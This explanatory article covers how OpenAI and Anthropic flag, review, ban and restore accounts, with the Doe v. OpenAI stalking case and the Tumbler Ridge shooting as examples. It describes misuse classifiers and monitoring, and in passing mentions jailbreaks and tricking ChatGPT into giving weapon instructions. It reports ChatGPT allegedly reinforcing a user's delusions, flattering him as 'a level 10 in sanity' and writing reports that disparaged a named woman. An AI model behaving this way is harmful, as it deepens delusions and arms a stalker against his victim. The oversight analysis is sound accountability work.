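# When human reviewers overrule automated misuse classifiers at AI companies

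## How AI companies flag, review, ban and restore accounts

Companies that run AI chatbots forbid uses such as planning violence, running scams or producing sexual images of children. They enforce these rules first with software called a misuse classifier, which scores conversations or accounts for signs of forbidden use and flags those with high scores as possible violations. A human reviewer then examines the flagged account and decides, or recommends, what the company should do.

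An override occurs when a human reviewer departs from what the classifier indicated. It may save a crime novelist from an undeserved ban, or it may give a dangerous person access to the chatbot again, as the plaintiff alleges in the lawsuit Doe v. OpenAI. How often reviewers decide correctly probably depends a good deal on when they enter the process and what information they see. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and Anthropic, the maker of Claude, have both publicly described that process, though OpenAI has given more detail about its reviewers.

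### From conversation to flag

Suppose that over two weeks a ChatGPT user asks which weapons past attackers carried and how office buildings lock their doors at night, and in between complains about a former manager. No single message is alarming. OpenAI acknowledges in *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) that one message may seem harmless while a pattern across conversations suggests something worse. Its detection tools include classifiers, blocklists and reasoning models, which are language models that work through a problem in writing before they answer. They also include hash-matching, which compares a digital fingerprint of an uploaded file with those of known illegal images.

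Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes classifiers that are themselves Claude models, some prompted and some specially trained. They run alongside the main conversation, and each is assigned to one type of harm. Together they must process trillions of tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) without using too much computing power or penalising too much harmless use. Some misuse, such as an automated influence operation, is visible only across many interactions. To catch it, Anthropic summarises individual interactions and then analyses the summaries for signs of misuse by the account as a whole.

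A score becomes a flag when it crosses a threshold that the company sets. A lower threshold catches more dangerous users but also flags more harmless ones. OpenAI gave an example of a threshold set too high in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025). ChatGPT had let through some content that it should have blocked, usually because the classifier underestimated its severity, and OpenAI was adjusting its thresholds to fix this. That example is about blocking content, but banning accounts involves the same trade-off.

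### Acting first or looking first

The next step depends on the kind of harm. In some cases the software acts at once and a person reviews the case afterwards. In its 2024 report under the EU's Digital Services Act, a law on how online services moderate content, OpenAI said that when a classifier identifies a possible child abuse image, the system temporarily removes it and a human moderator then examines it. If the moderator finds the image illegal, OpenAI removes it permanently and reports it to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the American clearing house for such reports. If not, the image goes back for an ordinary check against the company's own rules.

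Other automatic steps stop short of a ban. Anthropic can add instructions to Claude's prompt mid-conversation to steer the reply, and in a narrow set of cases can stop Claude from replying altogether. OpenAI announced a similar measure for violence in October 2026. According to *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026), ChatGPT will be able to end a chat automatically when a user seems to be fixating on violence or on seriously harming someone, and OpenAI may temporarily pause the account after several such endings. The user with the grudge against a manager might therefore have a chat ended, and perhaps the account paused, before facing anything more serious.

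In a description covering 2024, OpenAI said that an automated system tracked each account's history of violations, sent warnings and could lead to termination after repeated misuse. The individual violations behind a termination were "typically a result of manual review by human agents". OpenAI has since added detection tools and automatic penalties.

If a company reviews flags before acting on them, a reviewer who disagrees with the classifier dismisses the flag, and the user probably never hears of it. If the company acts first, overriding the classifier means undoing an action that has already affected the user.

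### What the reviewer does

When OpenAI detects users who are planning to harm others, it sends their conversations to what it called "specialized pipelines", where a small team trained on its usage policies reads them. OpenAI said in August 2025 that this team could ban accounts and that the company might report a user to the police if reviewers found an imminent threat of serious physical harm. To respect users' privacy, it was not then reporting those who threatened only themselves.

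Eight months later OpenAI described the reviewer's task more fully. The reviewer considers the flagged exchange, the conversation around it and any relevant pattern of behaviour over time, with limited access to information about the user. OpenAI says it has people do this because automated systems may pick up signals of concern "without fully capturing intent or nuance". The reviewer can find a violation, dismiss the flag, give it low priority, or escalate the case, which means passing it to someone with more expertise or authority inside the company for closer examination. Investigators then assess the overall risk using structured criteria, and mental health and behavioural experts help with the difficult cases. This stage can lead to a referral, meaning a report to the police or another outside authority.

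The reviewer decides whether the user broke the rules and whether the user may carry out an act of violence. These are separate questions, though OpenAI's wording joins them with "and/or", and a ban resolves only the first. A novelist who tricks ChatGPT into giving weapon-building instructions has broken the rules but threatens nobody. Somebody who means to attack a former manager may ask only about office doors, which breaks no rule.

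It is unclear whether a person looks at every flag. According to the April 2026 statement, trained personnel routinely assess flagged accounts and conversations. *Transparency & content moderation*, a more general page that OpenAI updated the following week, states only that its team "may review flagged content". The statement is about violence and the page covers every kind of violation, so both could be accurate if people review flags for violence but not those for spam.

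Anthropic mentions "a combination of automated systems and human review" but barely describes the human part. An older Anthropic page, *Preventing and monitoring model misuse*, which was online by May 2024, gives more detail. Rules and thresholds triggered automated actions and reviews, while the company queued human reviews to audit the automated systems and decide edge cases. If Anthropic still works this way, software handles ordinary cases alone. The number of bans also suggests this. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* gives 11.4 million banned accounts for the first half of 2026, or about 63,000 a day, and it is hard to believe that a person read through each of them beforehand.

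### Penalty, appeal and restoration

As of November 2026, OpenAI's help pages list a warning, a temporary safety suspension and permanent closure as possible actions against an account. A warning does not itself restrict the account, but continued violations after it may lead to closure. OpenAI does not escalate gradually for some offences. It claims zero tolerance for the use of its tools to assist violence, and a ban on those grounds may extend to the user's other accounts and include measures to detect new ones.

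A ban does not always mean that the user misused the service. Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals* lists repeated violations of the company's usage policy as a reason for banning an account, but also creating an account from a country where Anthropic does not offer its service. Reporting categories can also be broader than their names suggest. OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* explains that the company filed its warnings under suspension of service, a category that most readers would expect to include only people who had lost access.

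Users who think the company made a mistake can appeal. OpenAI puts an appeal link in the email that announces the penalty. The company asks users for their account details, relevant information about the activity, why they think the decision was wrong, and any evidence that someone else accessed the account. At Anthropic, banned users log in and fill out a form, and the Safeguards team, which enforces the usage policy, can investigate further. In November 2026, Anthropic warned that replies were taking longer than normal after a recent launch.

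If the appeal succeeds, the company restores the user's access, though OpenAI cautions that a review does not guarantee this. The new information at this stage comes from the banned user, who has a strong incentive to give an innocent explanation. That explanation may be what the reviewer lacked, for example if the user asked many questions about guns while working on a manuscript. But nothing on OpenAI's list of what to include in an appeal would bring in anyone else's view, such as the former manager's.

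### Two ways to be wrong

A false positive is a harmless user whom the company treats as dangerous. A post on OpenAI's user forum, *Clearer Warning Messages When Requests Exceed the Scope of Information*, mentions a Japanese manga artist whom OpenAI reportedly suspended for repeatedly asking about weapons for creative work. The post is second-hand and doesn't include OpenAI's side, but if the facts are as reported, this is a clear false positive. A false negative is a dangerous user whom the company treats as harmless. If the user with the grudge really is planning an attack, and a reviewer mistakes the questions for research and closes the case, the result is a false negative, even though the classifier was right.

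Both the classifier and the reviewer can produce false positives and false negatives. When a reviewer dismisses a flag or lifts a ban, the decision either corrects a false positive or creates a false negative. Reviewers cannot catch misuse that the classifier missed, because accounts it never flagged do not reach their queue. Companies need other ways to find those users. OpenAI has investigators who search for particular kinds of abuse, such as scams, and it takes reports from outsiders. Anthropic compares unusual spikes in account activity with typical usage and monitors forums where people who misuse its models might gather.

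### Three decisions that count as overruling

People speak of reviewers "overruling" the software when they mean quite different acts.

The least visible way for reviewers to overrule a classifier is to dismiss a flag before any penalty. The user has nothing to appeal, and nobody outside the company knows that the classifier flagged anything. OpenAI lets reviewers dismiss a flag if the user broke no rule or the risk is low, and it groups dismissed cases with those that reviewers only moved down the queue. The public would probably learn that a dismissal was a serious mistake only through a leak or a court case.

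Restoring an account after a ban is a bigger step, because the reviewer contradicts a decision the company has already acted on, and quite possibly a colleague. If people typically confirm the violations that lead to terminations, as OpenAI described for 2024, then in many restorations one person is overruling another, and the classifier is involved only indirectly. Anthropic publishes a count of restored accounts.

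A company can ban a user yet decline to escalate the case or refer it to the police. It confirms the classifier's finding that the user broke the rules and closes the account, but concludes that the danger does not justify a call to the police. A classifier that scores conversations for rule-breaking may not assess whether to call, in which case any disagreement is between people. In the Tumbler Ridge case in British Columbia, for example, reviewers wanted to call the police and OpenAI declined. That was a manager overruling a reviewer, so evidence about how well people correct machines is only indirectly relevant.

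### When the reviewer is a model

Some review is done by software rather than people. OpenAI's detection tools include reasoning models, which can weigh context in ways that a simple scoring program cannot. In May 2025, Anthropic set out protections against attempts to extract dangerous information. These paired real-time classifiers with more powerful ones that check the traffic again afterwards to identify jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards).

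It is harder to establish who decides appeals. OpenAI said explicitly that a human agent reviewed appeals against terminations in 2024. On its general moderation page of May 2026, it says it reassesses the case and reverses the penalty if the appeal succeeds, but doesn't specify whether a person reassesses it. A developer in Kazakhstan, whose account OpenAI deactivated in March 2026, wrote in *API Organization Deactivated Without Prior Warning* that an "AI support agent" had questioned him during his appeal. He said OpenAI rejected the appeal in under 24 hours and ruled out further ones. This is one user's complaint, and a person may still have made the decision after a chatbot gathered the facts.

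If one model raises a flag and another clears it, no human has overruled the classifier. A person may also make the decision after reading a model's summary of the account. That reviewer can catch a mistake in the model's reasoning but not a message that the summary left out. Neither company has disclosed whether reviewers of violent threats read summaries or the full conversations.

### What the companies leave out

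These descriptions do not specify how many reviewers there are, whether they are employees or contractors, or how long they spend on a case. The closest to a staffing figure is OpenAI's mention of a "small team." OpenAI does report that internal experts regularly check its reviewers' work and give them more training where they find patterns of error, but it does not report the error rate. "Relevant patterns of behavior over time" could mean a year of conversations or the last few days. It is also unclear whether the reviewer sees the classifier's score, whether the person who decides an appeal sees the notes of the person who imposed the ban, and whether one reviewer alone can restore an account in the most serious categories.

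European law may fill part of the gap, because it requires the largest online services to publish how many content moderators they have for each language and how accurate their automated moderation is. According to Tech Policy Press' *What ChatGPT's DSA designation means for OpenAI and the EU*, the European Commission has designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine, and the resulting duties apply from January 2027. It is unclear whether the published headcount would include the people who read private conversations about violence, because the law covers only some features of a chatbot. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) leaves out the parts of Claude.ai that the law doesn't cover.

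## A ban for mass-casualty weapons reversed in a day: Doe v. OpenAI

Outsiders rarely see what happens when a company restores a banned account. Part of one such case became public in April 2026 because the banned user had blind-copied his former girlfriend on his emails with OpenAI. She sued the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco under the name Jane Doe. Her lawyers at Edelson PC set out her allegations in the complaint, *Jane Doe v. OpenAI Foundation* (2026). In *Declaration of Jane Doe* (2026), she gave her own account under penalty of perjury and attached copies of the emails.

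The emails show what OpenAI told the user and when, but there is much less evidence of what he typed into ChatGPT. Doe had no access to his chat logs when she sued, and her lawyers relied on the documents he had sent her, his descriptions of his chats, the emails and the changes in his behaviour. None of the exhibits is an internal OpenAI record.

### The user and his reports

The user was a 53-year-old Silicon Valley entrepreneur who had spent months talking to GPT-4o, a ChatGPT model that OpenAI has since retired. He came to believe he had found a cure for sleep apnoea and that powerful people were after him. Doe alleges that ChatGPT encouraged these beliefs and treated helicopters near his home as a sign of surveillance. ChatGPT may have fed his fears, but it probably didn't start them, because he wrote in a July 2025 email that he had feared for his life since February 2022, before ChatGPT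 existed.

Doe urged him to get an outside opinion. Because he trusted ChatGPT more than he trusted people, she sent him a prompt in late July asking it to check one of his emails for signs of disturbed thinking. He replied that he had already used and improved the prompt, and that ChatGPT now scored him as "a level 10 in sanity".

He also had ChatGPT write reports on Doe in the style of clinical papers, dozens of them, according to her lawyers. One rated his integrity at 96% and hers at 26%. He sent such reports to her family, friends and colleagues. Doe attached two of them as printed ChatGPT pages, so there is little doubt that they exist. One ends with ChatGPT offering "a PDF version for distribution". An email of 2 August shows that he had already sent Doe some reports before the ban.

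### Banned and restored

Around 28 August 2025, OpenAI told the user that it had identified "ongoing activity" in the category "Mass Casualty Weapons" and was deactivating his account. It did not tell him which messages had led to the decision. Doe's lawyers say OpenAI had never publicly mentioned a classifier for this category, so outsiders can only guess what it detects.

The lawyers attribute both the flag and the ban to an automated system. That fits what OpenAI has said about how it detects misuse, but the notice to the user doesn't show whether either was automated. In 2024, people typically confirmed the violations behind OpenAI's terminations. If that was still the practice, a reviewer may have agreed with the classifier before the ban took effect.

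The user appealed at once. At 1:44 p.m. OpenAI wrote that it was upholding the ban "after carefully reviewing your account" and would consider no further appeals. He later complained that this review had taken 33 minutes. At 12:13 p.m. the next day, 29 August, OpenAI wrote, "We have determined that we incorrectly deactivated your account access," and apologised for any inconvenience. The user thanked the company for restoring his account after a "second appeal", so OpenAI apparently reviewed the ban again despite having ruled that out.

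These emails are strong evidence of the ban, the failed appeal and the reversal, but weak evidence of who reversed the ban. Doe's lawyers allege that a human member of the safety team reviewed the account and decided that the ban was a "mistake". OpenAI's email came from a no-reply address, ended with "The OpenAI team" and did not use that word. The allegation is plausible, because OpenAI said that human agents reviewed such appeals in 2024. But software may have rescored the account, or a person may have approved what software recommended. Even if a person reversed the ban, they may have been overruling another reviewer who had upheld it the day before.

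The lawyers also argue that OpenAI withdrew only the penalty, since it never retracted its finding about weapons. They are inferring a lot from what looks like a form letter. OpenAI had given one reason for the ban, so if it then concluded that the ban was incorrect, it presumably no longer believed that reason.

### Two conversation titles

The most alarming details in the complaint are two conversation titles, "Violence list expansion" and "Fetal suffocation calculation". In the opening pages, Doe's lawyers write that the account contained these conversations and imply that the reviewer could have seen them. They later attribute the titles to a screenshot that the user sent Doe on about 25 September, nearly four weeks after OpenAI restored his account, and use them to argue that he was getting worse after the restoration.

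He could have started either conversation before or after the ban, so the screenshot doesn't show what was in the account on 29 August. Doe had not read the conversations when she sued. ChatGPT normally names conversations automatically, so the wording of the titles may not be his.

In *Should Court Order OpenAI to Cut off ChatGPT Access* (2026), a post on his blog The Volokh Conspiracy, law professor Eugene Volokh says the second title probably refers to the user's theory that sleep apnoea in pregnant women suffocates their fetuses. Volokh calls this guesswork, but it fits the exhibits well. After the restoration, the user sent OpenAI a list of his papers, including one on "Fetal Asphyxiation from Maternal Sleep Apnea" and another about 400 million asphyxiations in the womb every night. Volokh offers no innocent explanation for "Violence list expansion", which is harder to explain away.

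### Emails to the safety team

The user's paid Pro subscription did not come back with his account, and he sent OpenAI an error message that still described the account as deleted or deactivated. He wrote to the company's Trust and Safety address to demand a conversation with management, compensation, and the exact words that had triggered the ban. He suspected that ChatGPT's use of the word "aerosolized" had caused it.

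In one of these emails he linked to a ChatGPT report on Doe that he called "AI scientific research". Her lawyers say the report gave her full name, and that anyone at OpenAI who read it would have understood that he was fixated on her. That is probably true of anyone who opened the link, but someone who read only the email would have learned little more than that he felt he had suffered "relational abuse".

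On 31 August an OpenAI employee named Danica replied to his complaint about his subscription. She asked him to check that he had logged in to the right account and to send a screen recording if the problem continued. In his next, more disturbing message, he begged for a phone call, called the matter one of "life or death" and claimed to be writing roughly 215 scientific papers, so fast that he had no time to read them.

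The lawyers say OpenAI responded by restoring his full Pro access, though he wrote that he had bought the subscription again. These emails came after the ban was lifted, so they cannot count against whoever lifted it. He threatened no violence in them, but they suggest a man in a mental health crisis, and they reached the safety team within days of a weapons flag. That seems reason enough for a second look at the account.

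### Doe's notice and OpenAI's reply

On 13 November the user sent OpenAI an email titled "CRIMINAL_DISCOVERY", accusing the medical industry of corrupting the literature on breathing for more than a century. He blind-copied Doe again. At 10:39 that morning she forwarded the email to OpenAI's safety and support addresses with a formal notice, and copied contacts at the FBI and the San Francisco police.

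Doe named the user, gave his email address and identified him as "my ex-boyfriend and stalker". She described seven months of harassment. In one example, he had sent a ChatGPT analysis that scored her 31.2 out of 120 to her family, friends, managers and business associates, and to his own family. She said ChatGPT made the stalking worse by letting him produce far more material than he could have written alone, and by producing authoritative-sounding documents that confirmed his delusions and made him more extreme and less predictable. She asked OpenAI to ban him permanently and preserve his data, and she offered further documents.

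Her notice contained no explicit threat of violence and didn't mention the August ban, although she knew about it from emails he had copied to her. OpenAI had its own record of the ban, and an employee who considered the flag and the notice together would have had much more reason to worry than one who saw only one of them. Even without the flag, the conduct she described appears to break OpenAI's rules, which her lawyers say prohibited harassment, defamation and the evaluation of people by their personal traits or social behaviour.

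An employee replied from OpenAI's support address at 3:22 p.m. the next day, signing with only a first name. The employee called Doe's report "extremely serious and troubling" and assured her that OpenAI was carefully reviewing it, but could not discuss action against a particular user for privacy reasons. Doe's lawyers say that OpenAI promised "appropriate action", but OpenAI made this conditional, writing that it takes such action "where violations of our policies are identified". Doe heard nothing more from OpenAI after this reply.

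OpenAI had told her that it would not discuss enforcement, so it may have acted without telling her, but it evidently did not ban him permanently. *Plaintiff Jane Doe's Ex Parte Application for a Temporary Restraining Order* (Edelson PC, 2026) states that the account was active and unrestricted until her lawyers intervened in April. OpenAI says it suspended the account that month, which implies that it was still open. It is not known whether anyone examined the account in November or warned the user.

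### Threats, arrest and lawsuit

Two days after the notice, the user left Doe a voicemail accusing her of harming young people. On 30 December he left another, "checking to see if you're alive". The next day he told her she was running out of time to avoid prison and keep her "legs intact". Later that day he wrote in an encoded message to her and her family that she had disappeared and that he had no evidence she was alive. On 6 January 2026 he texted her, "Who is going to kill you?"

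Doe swore to all of these threats in her declaration, but the evidence that ChatGPT played a part in them is weaker. Her lawyers allege that he used ChatGPT to encode the 31 December message in Base64, a standard way of writing data as plain text. Doe states only that he sent the message and told the recipients to paste it into any AI to decode it. Many free tools can do this encoding.

Police arrested him later in January, and prosecutors charged him with four felony counts of communicating bomb threats and assault with a deadly weapon. The criminal court found him incompetent to stand trial and ordered him to a mental health facility. On 8 April it released him and dismissed the charges because the state had taken too long to transfer him there from jail. No court had decided whether the felony allegations were true. A separate arrest warrant alleged electronic harassment and stalking,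 both misdemeanours.

Doe sued on 9 April, bringing six claims, including negligence, defective design and negligent entrustment (giving something dangerous to a person likely to misuse it). Besides damages, she wants the court to make OpenAI promptly escalate credible stalking reports and to stop it from reversing safety flags "without documented review and justification".

Volokh doubts that most of the claims will succeed. In The Volokh Conspiracy's *Lawsuit Against OpenAI for Allegedly Fueling User's Delusions* (2026), he notes that Doe's injuries appear to be emotional, whereas product liability generally requires physical injury and negligence usually does too. Courts have also tended to reject negligence claims over harm caused by the content of speech, such as films and video games. He thinks a negligent defamation claim might be viable, because ChatGPT allegedly made false and damaging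 statements about her, but her lawyers had not brought one. His objections to the speech-based claims seem weaker when applied to OpenAI's decision to restore the account, because that decision was about access to a service.

### The restraining order and the user's right to speak

On the day the criminal court ordered the user's release, Doe's lawyers asked OpenAI to close his account, and OpenAI suspended it without waiting for a court order. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026) reports that the company dates the suspension to 8 April, "when it was first informed of the situation". Doe's lawyers say that OpenAI offered the suspension on 9 April, "pending a full review", after they announced they were going to court. "First informed" is odd because Doe had already notified OpenAI in November, unless OpenAI meant the user's release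 from custody.

According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker's Delusion Through ChatGPT* (2026), an OpenAI spokesperson said on 10 April that the company was reviewing the filing and had suspended the relevant accounts. The spokesperson added that OpenAI had continued to improve how ChatGPT responds to signs of mental distress, but these comments do not explain the restoration in August.

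Doe wanted a court order because OpenAI had already lifted one ban on this user. She also asked that the company block any new accounts, tell her if he tried to return, warn the police and other potential victims of any threats, and hand over his chat logs. On 13 April Judge Harold Kahn ordered OpenAI to keep the account suspended until a hearing on 6 May and to give the logs to her lawyers by 17 April.

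OpenAI raised a free-speech objection at the hearing, according to a summary by Volokh's research assistant, who listened in. Volokh relays it in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Court Orders OpenAI to Cut off (for 3 Weeks) ChatGPT Access*. The company relied on Packingham v. North Carolina, a 2017 case in which the US Supreme Court struck down a state law that kept registered sex offenders off many social media sites. OpenAI argued that barring someone from ChatGPT for every purpose, including looking up information, would likewise be far too broad.

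The comparison is limited because North Carolina had excluded a whole class of people from many sites, while Kahn's order covered one man and one company for about three weeks. OpenAI had also already suspended him, so the order's immediate effect was to prevent the company from reinstating him. Still, the order blocked harmless uses along with harmful ones. A ban on generating material about Doe would have been narrower, though probably much harder to enforce.

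Volokh shares the concern. He believes the First Amendment applies when a court orders OpenAI to cut off a user, although it does not prevent the company from doing so on its own. He asks whether a court could also order Google to close someone's Gmail account. He is also troubled that the user was not a party to the case and had no chance to object. As far as he knows, the judge did not discuss the user's rights. Volokh accepts that courts can restrict the speech of people in jail or under commitment. He also accepts that an emergency order might be justifiable, especially if a court had found that the person committed a crime and was seriously unwell. In this case, a court had found the user incompetent to stand trial but had not convicted him.

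It is unclear what the court decided on 6 May, or how OpenAI has formally answered Doe's claims. In a different case, over a mass shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argued that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. The first argument would be harder to make against Doe, who had written to the company and named the man she feared. Another court may rule on these duties first, since OpenAI faced more than 50 consumer-harm lawsuits by September 2026 (Dupré, 2026, *OpenAI Is Now Facing Over 50 Consumer Harm and Wrongful Death Lawsuits*).

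### Was the restoration a mistake?

Doe's lawyers argue that the user's arrest proved the original ban was right. If the charges were true, he was dangerous by January, but that doesn't show he was seeking help with mass-casualty weapons in August. The weapons flag could have been a false positive even if he was a danger to a former partner.

Perhaps the reviewer correctly found that the weapons flag was a false positive. False positives are common when the danger is rare, and this user's interests could easily have produced one. His papers covered "Aerosol Mechanics", airway biology and the body's response to chemical stimuli. Out of context, questions about how droplets travel into the lungs might look like questions about spreading a poison or a germ. The user's own guess about "aerosolized" supports this explanation, although he had an obvious reason to prefer an innocent one.

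Or the flagged messages may really have concerned weapons, and the reviewer who reversed the ban may have skimmed them or given in to a persistent customer. OpenAI reached opposite conclusions within a day, so at least one was wrong. But the only evidence of haste is the user's remark about 33 minutes, which concerns the review that upheld the ban. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how long the second review took.

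A third possibility is that the reviewer checked only the flagged category, correctly concluded that the messages were not about weapons, and never opened the reports on Doe. This is compatible with the first explanation, and the two together seem more likely than a simple mistake. They fit OpenAI's statement that it had deactivated the account incorrectly, and they explain how it could restore a user who was already circulating those reports.

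Even a reviewer who read the reports might have missed the stalking. Many people complain to ChatGPT about a former partner, and the reports would not show that he was sending them to her relatives and colleagues. The offer of a version "for distribution" was a hint at most. Doe could see what he did with the reports, but she did not tell OpenAI until November.

The chat logs should show whether the flagged messages concerned weapons or breathing, and so whether the flag was false, but not what the reviewer read. Finding that out would require OpenAI's record of which conversations the reviewer opened and for how long, the reviewer's notes and instructions, and the text of the second appeal. The review was too narrow if the reviewer studied the flagged messages and opened nothing else, and hurried if the reviewer closed the case within a minute or two or overlooked plain requests for help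 with a weapon. Edelson PC asked the court for OpenAI's internal communications about the flag and the restoration, and for its records on Doe's notice. These might reveal whether anyone in November connected her report with the August ban.

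## When reviewers want to call the police and the company declines: Tumbler Ridge

OpenAI upheld its ban on the user in the Tumbler Ridge case, whereas it had reversed the one in Doe's case. Its software flagged her account in June 2025, reviewers agreed that she had broken the rules, and OpenAI closed the account. Staff disagreed about whether to tell the police as well, and the company decided not to. Eight months later the user killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in northern British Columbia.

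OpenAI has confirmed the outline of these events. The most damaging details come from unnamed insiders and from the plaintiffs in 41 lawsuits.

### What OpenAI has confirmed

OpenAI gave its fullest account in a letter of 26 February 2026 from Ann O'Leary, its vice president of global policy, to Evan Solomon, Canada's minister for AI. O'Leary (2026) wrote that an automated system detected the account and sent it to human reviewers, who had to decide whether the user had violated the usage policy and whether to refer her to the police. OpenAI banned her but, based on what it could see at the time, "did not identify credible and imminent planning" that met its threshold for a referral.

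The user, Jesse Van Rootselaar, had a second account. OpenAI had a system for catching banned users who come back, including those banned over violence, but it missed her. According to O'Leary, the company found the second account only after her name became public, and then gave it to the police.

On 10 February 2026 Van Rootselaar, who was 18, killed her mother and her 11-year-old half-brother at home. She then went to Tumbler Ridge Secondary School, where she killed five students and a member of staff, injured about 25 other people and killed herself. In April Sam Altman apologised in a letter to a local newspaper, saying he was "deeply sorry" that the company had not alerted the authorities. OpenAI confirmed to Fortune (2026) that the letter was genuine. The company has not disclosed who decided against alerting the authorities.

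### The debate among the staff

The Wall Street Journal's *OpenAI Employees Raised Alarms About Canada Shooting Suspect Months Ago* (2026) made the internal debate public. People familiar with the matter told the paper that over several days Van Rootselaar had described scenarios involving gun violence. About a dozen employees discussed what to do. Some saw the descriptions as a sign of possible real-world violence and urged the company's leaders to alert the Canadian police, but the leaders decided not to.

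These sources are anonymous, but OpenAI told the paper that it had considered contacting the police, so there is little doubt that some such discussion took place. How the staff divided is less clear. *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits* (McIntyre, 2026) reports the plaintiffs' claim that two employees who reviewed the account thought she posed a credible threat and recommended contacting the authorities. If only those two wanted to call, most of the dozen may have disagreed or had no firm view.

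In April, the first plaintiffs blamed OpenAI's leadership in general. In September, a new group made more specific allegations, which Bond (2026) reports alongside the company's reply in *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*. They allege that OpenAI's Intelligence and Investigations team found "a credible threat of gun violence against real people" and recommended alerting the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), but that the global affairs team, which handles public relations and political relationships, overruled the investigators. Deidre Rushlow, a teacher at the school, alleges that Chris Lehane, who leads global affairs, or someone in his chain of command made the decision, and that Altman ratified it.

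Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, called it "absolutely false" that Lehane was involved in the original decision or that the investigators report to Lehane. Kwon said the investigators and the legal department report to him. He also denied that politics or public relations played any part.

The allegation about Lehane looks weak for now. Rushlow makes it "on information and belief", a phrase lawyers use when their client has no direct knowledge, and she allows that it may have been somebody else in his department. Kwon's denial is specific enough that internal documents could disprove it, which gives it some weight, although he is defending his own teams. But in his statement to NPR, he did not deny that investigators had recommended a referral or say who turned it down. If a lawyer on Kwon's staff made the decision, the motive the plaintiffs allege would no longer apply, but somebody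 senior would still have overruled the people who had read the conversations.

That would not prove the decision wrong. Someone who sees many such cases may know how often an alarming conversation leads to no harm, and may want similar users to be treated similarly. But Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024, says in Brumfiel (2026), *Families sue OpenAI over Canadian mass shooter's use of ChatGPT*, that the case demonstrates the "moral hazard" of centralising authority over safety at a company like OpenAI. His experience there predates the ban, so his account is better evidence about the company in general than about this decision.

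### The threshold in June 2025

An OpenAI spokeswoman told The Wall Street Journal that a referral required a credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others. O'Leary wrote of credible and imminent "planning", which is a stricter test because people can be dangerous without writing out a plan. The reviewers may have applied something close to O'Leary's version. In explaining how the criteria had since become more flexible, she wrote that a user might not discuss "the target, means, and timing" of an attack, which suggests that the earlier criteria gave those details considerable weight. The policy that OpenAI published in August 2025 came two months after the ban, so outsiders must rely largely on the company's statements since the shooting to know which rule applied in June.

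OpenAI said it weighs the risk of violence against users' privacy and the distress that an unnecessary police visit can cause individuals and families. Both concerns are reasonable. According to the judge now hearing the lawsuits, Van Rootselaar had told ChatGPT that she was a minor struggling with her mental health. If a troubled teenager is writing violent fiction, a police visit could frighten the family and make the teenager less willing to confide in anyone. But her age and mental health could also have been reasons to worry more.

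The harder problem is that requiring a threat to be "imminent" covers a user who writes that he is driving to the school tonight, but excludes someone whose interest in violence builds over months. The attack came eight months after the ban, so it was probably not imminent in June, and whoever declined the referral may have applied the rule correctly. If so, the rule was at fault, and a more careful reviewer would have reached the same result.

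A call to the police might not have prevented the shooting. The Wall Street Journal reported that police had already visited Van Rootselaar's home several times over mental health concerns and had temporarily removed guns from it. One could argue that the police had plenty of warning and that a report from OpenAI would have added little.

But the police history may be the best argument for a referral. OpenAI could see a user's violent scenarios but knew little else about the user. The police knew about the guns and the mental health visits, but presumably not about the scenarios. Together these would have been much more worrying than either alone. This argument depends on when the visits took place, which is unclear, and on the referral reaching an officer who knew the family.

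### What OpenAI changed

O'Leary described several changes besides bringing mental health and behavioural experts into difficult cases. The referral criteria now allow for the possibility that a user poses an imminent risk without having discussed a target, a weapon or a date. OpenAI also promised to:

- keep revising the criteria with the Canadian government and outside experts, and be more open about its reports to the police
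- set up a direct point of contact with Canadian police
- get better at catching banned users who return, giving priority to the most dangerous
- periodically reassess the thresholds at which its software flags possible violence
- point users in distress to help in their own country or region.

OpenAI drew the most attention by saying that, under the new protocol, it "would refer the account banned in June 2025" if it discovered the account today. In saying this, the company comes close to conceding that the old threshold was too high. The statement is weaker evidence that the new threshold works, because anyone making that judgment now knows what the user went on to do. A fairer test would be to mix similar conversations with harmless ones and give them to reviewers who did not know what any of the users later did.

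It is unclear when the new criteria took effect. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had begun refining them with experts "several months ago", which could mean before the shooting. Global News asked exactly when the changes took effect and did not get an answer. If they were in force by December 2025, for example, OpenAI had a rule that would have called for a referral while the June case was closed in its records. Nothing the company has said suggests that it reviewed old cases when it relaxed the rule.

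Solomon asked for such a review in March, when he told Altman that OpenAI should reassess every message it had flagged in the past year for possible referral to the RCMP (Osman, 2026, *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons*). It is unclear whether OpenAI did this. The request was broad and could have sent the police many stale and harmless cases. Re-examining only the accounts that OpenAI had banned for violence would have been more manageable.

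By late April, OpenAI's stated rule was to notify the police when conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others". Imminence therefore remains part of the test, and the main change is how much evidence of it reviewers need. OpenAI added that it still discloses most bans, including those for violence, only to the user. It also planned to let adults name a trusted contact whom it could notify if they might need support. For users who had named someone, the company would then have an option between doing nothing and calling the police.

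### The lawsuits

Families of seven people killed or injured in the shooting sued OpenAI and Altman in federal court in San Francisco on 29 April 2026. Thirty more plaintiffs, including students, teachers and a principal who were at the school, sued on 2 September. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, attributes the new suits to OpenAI walking away from mediation, according to The Canadian Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026).

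The province announced its own suit on 21 September, as Mall (2026) reported in *B.C. is filing lawsuit against OpenAI in California*. It wants the court to order OpenAI to repay public money spent on recovery from the shooting and to change how it handles conversations that suggest a risk of violence. The local school district has sued too, and by November there were 41 cases.

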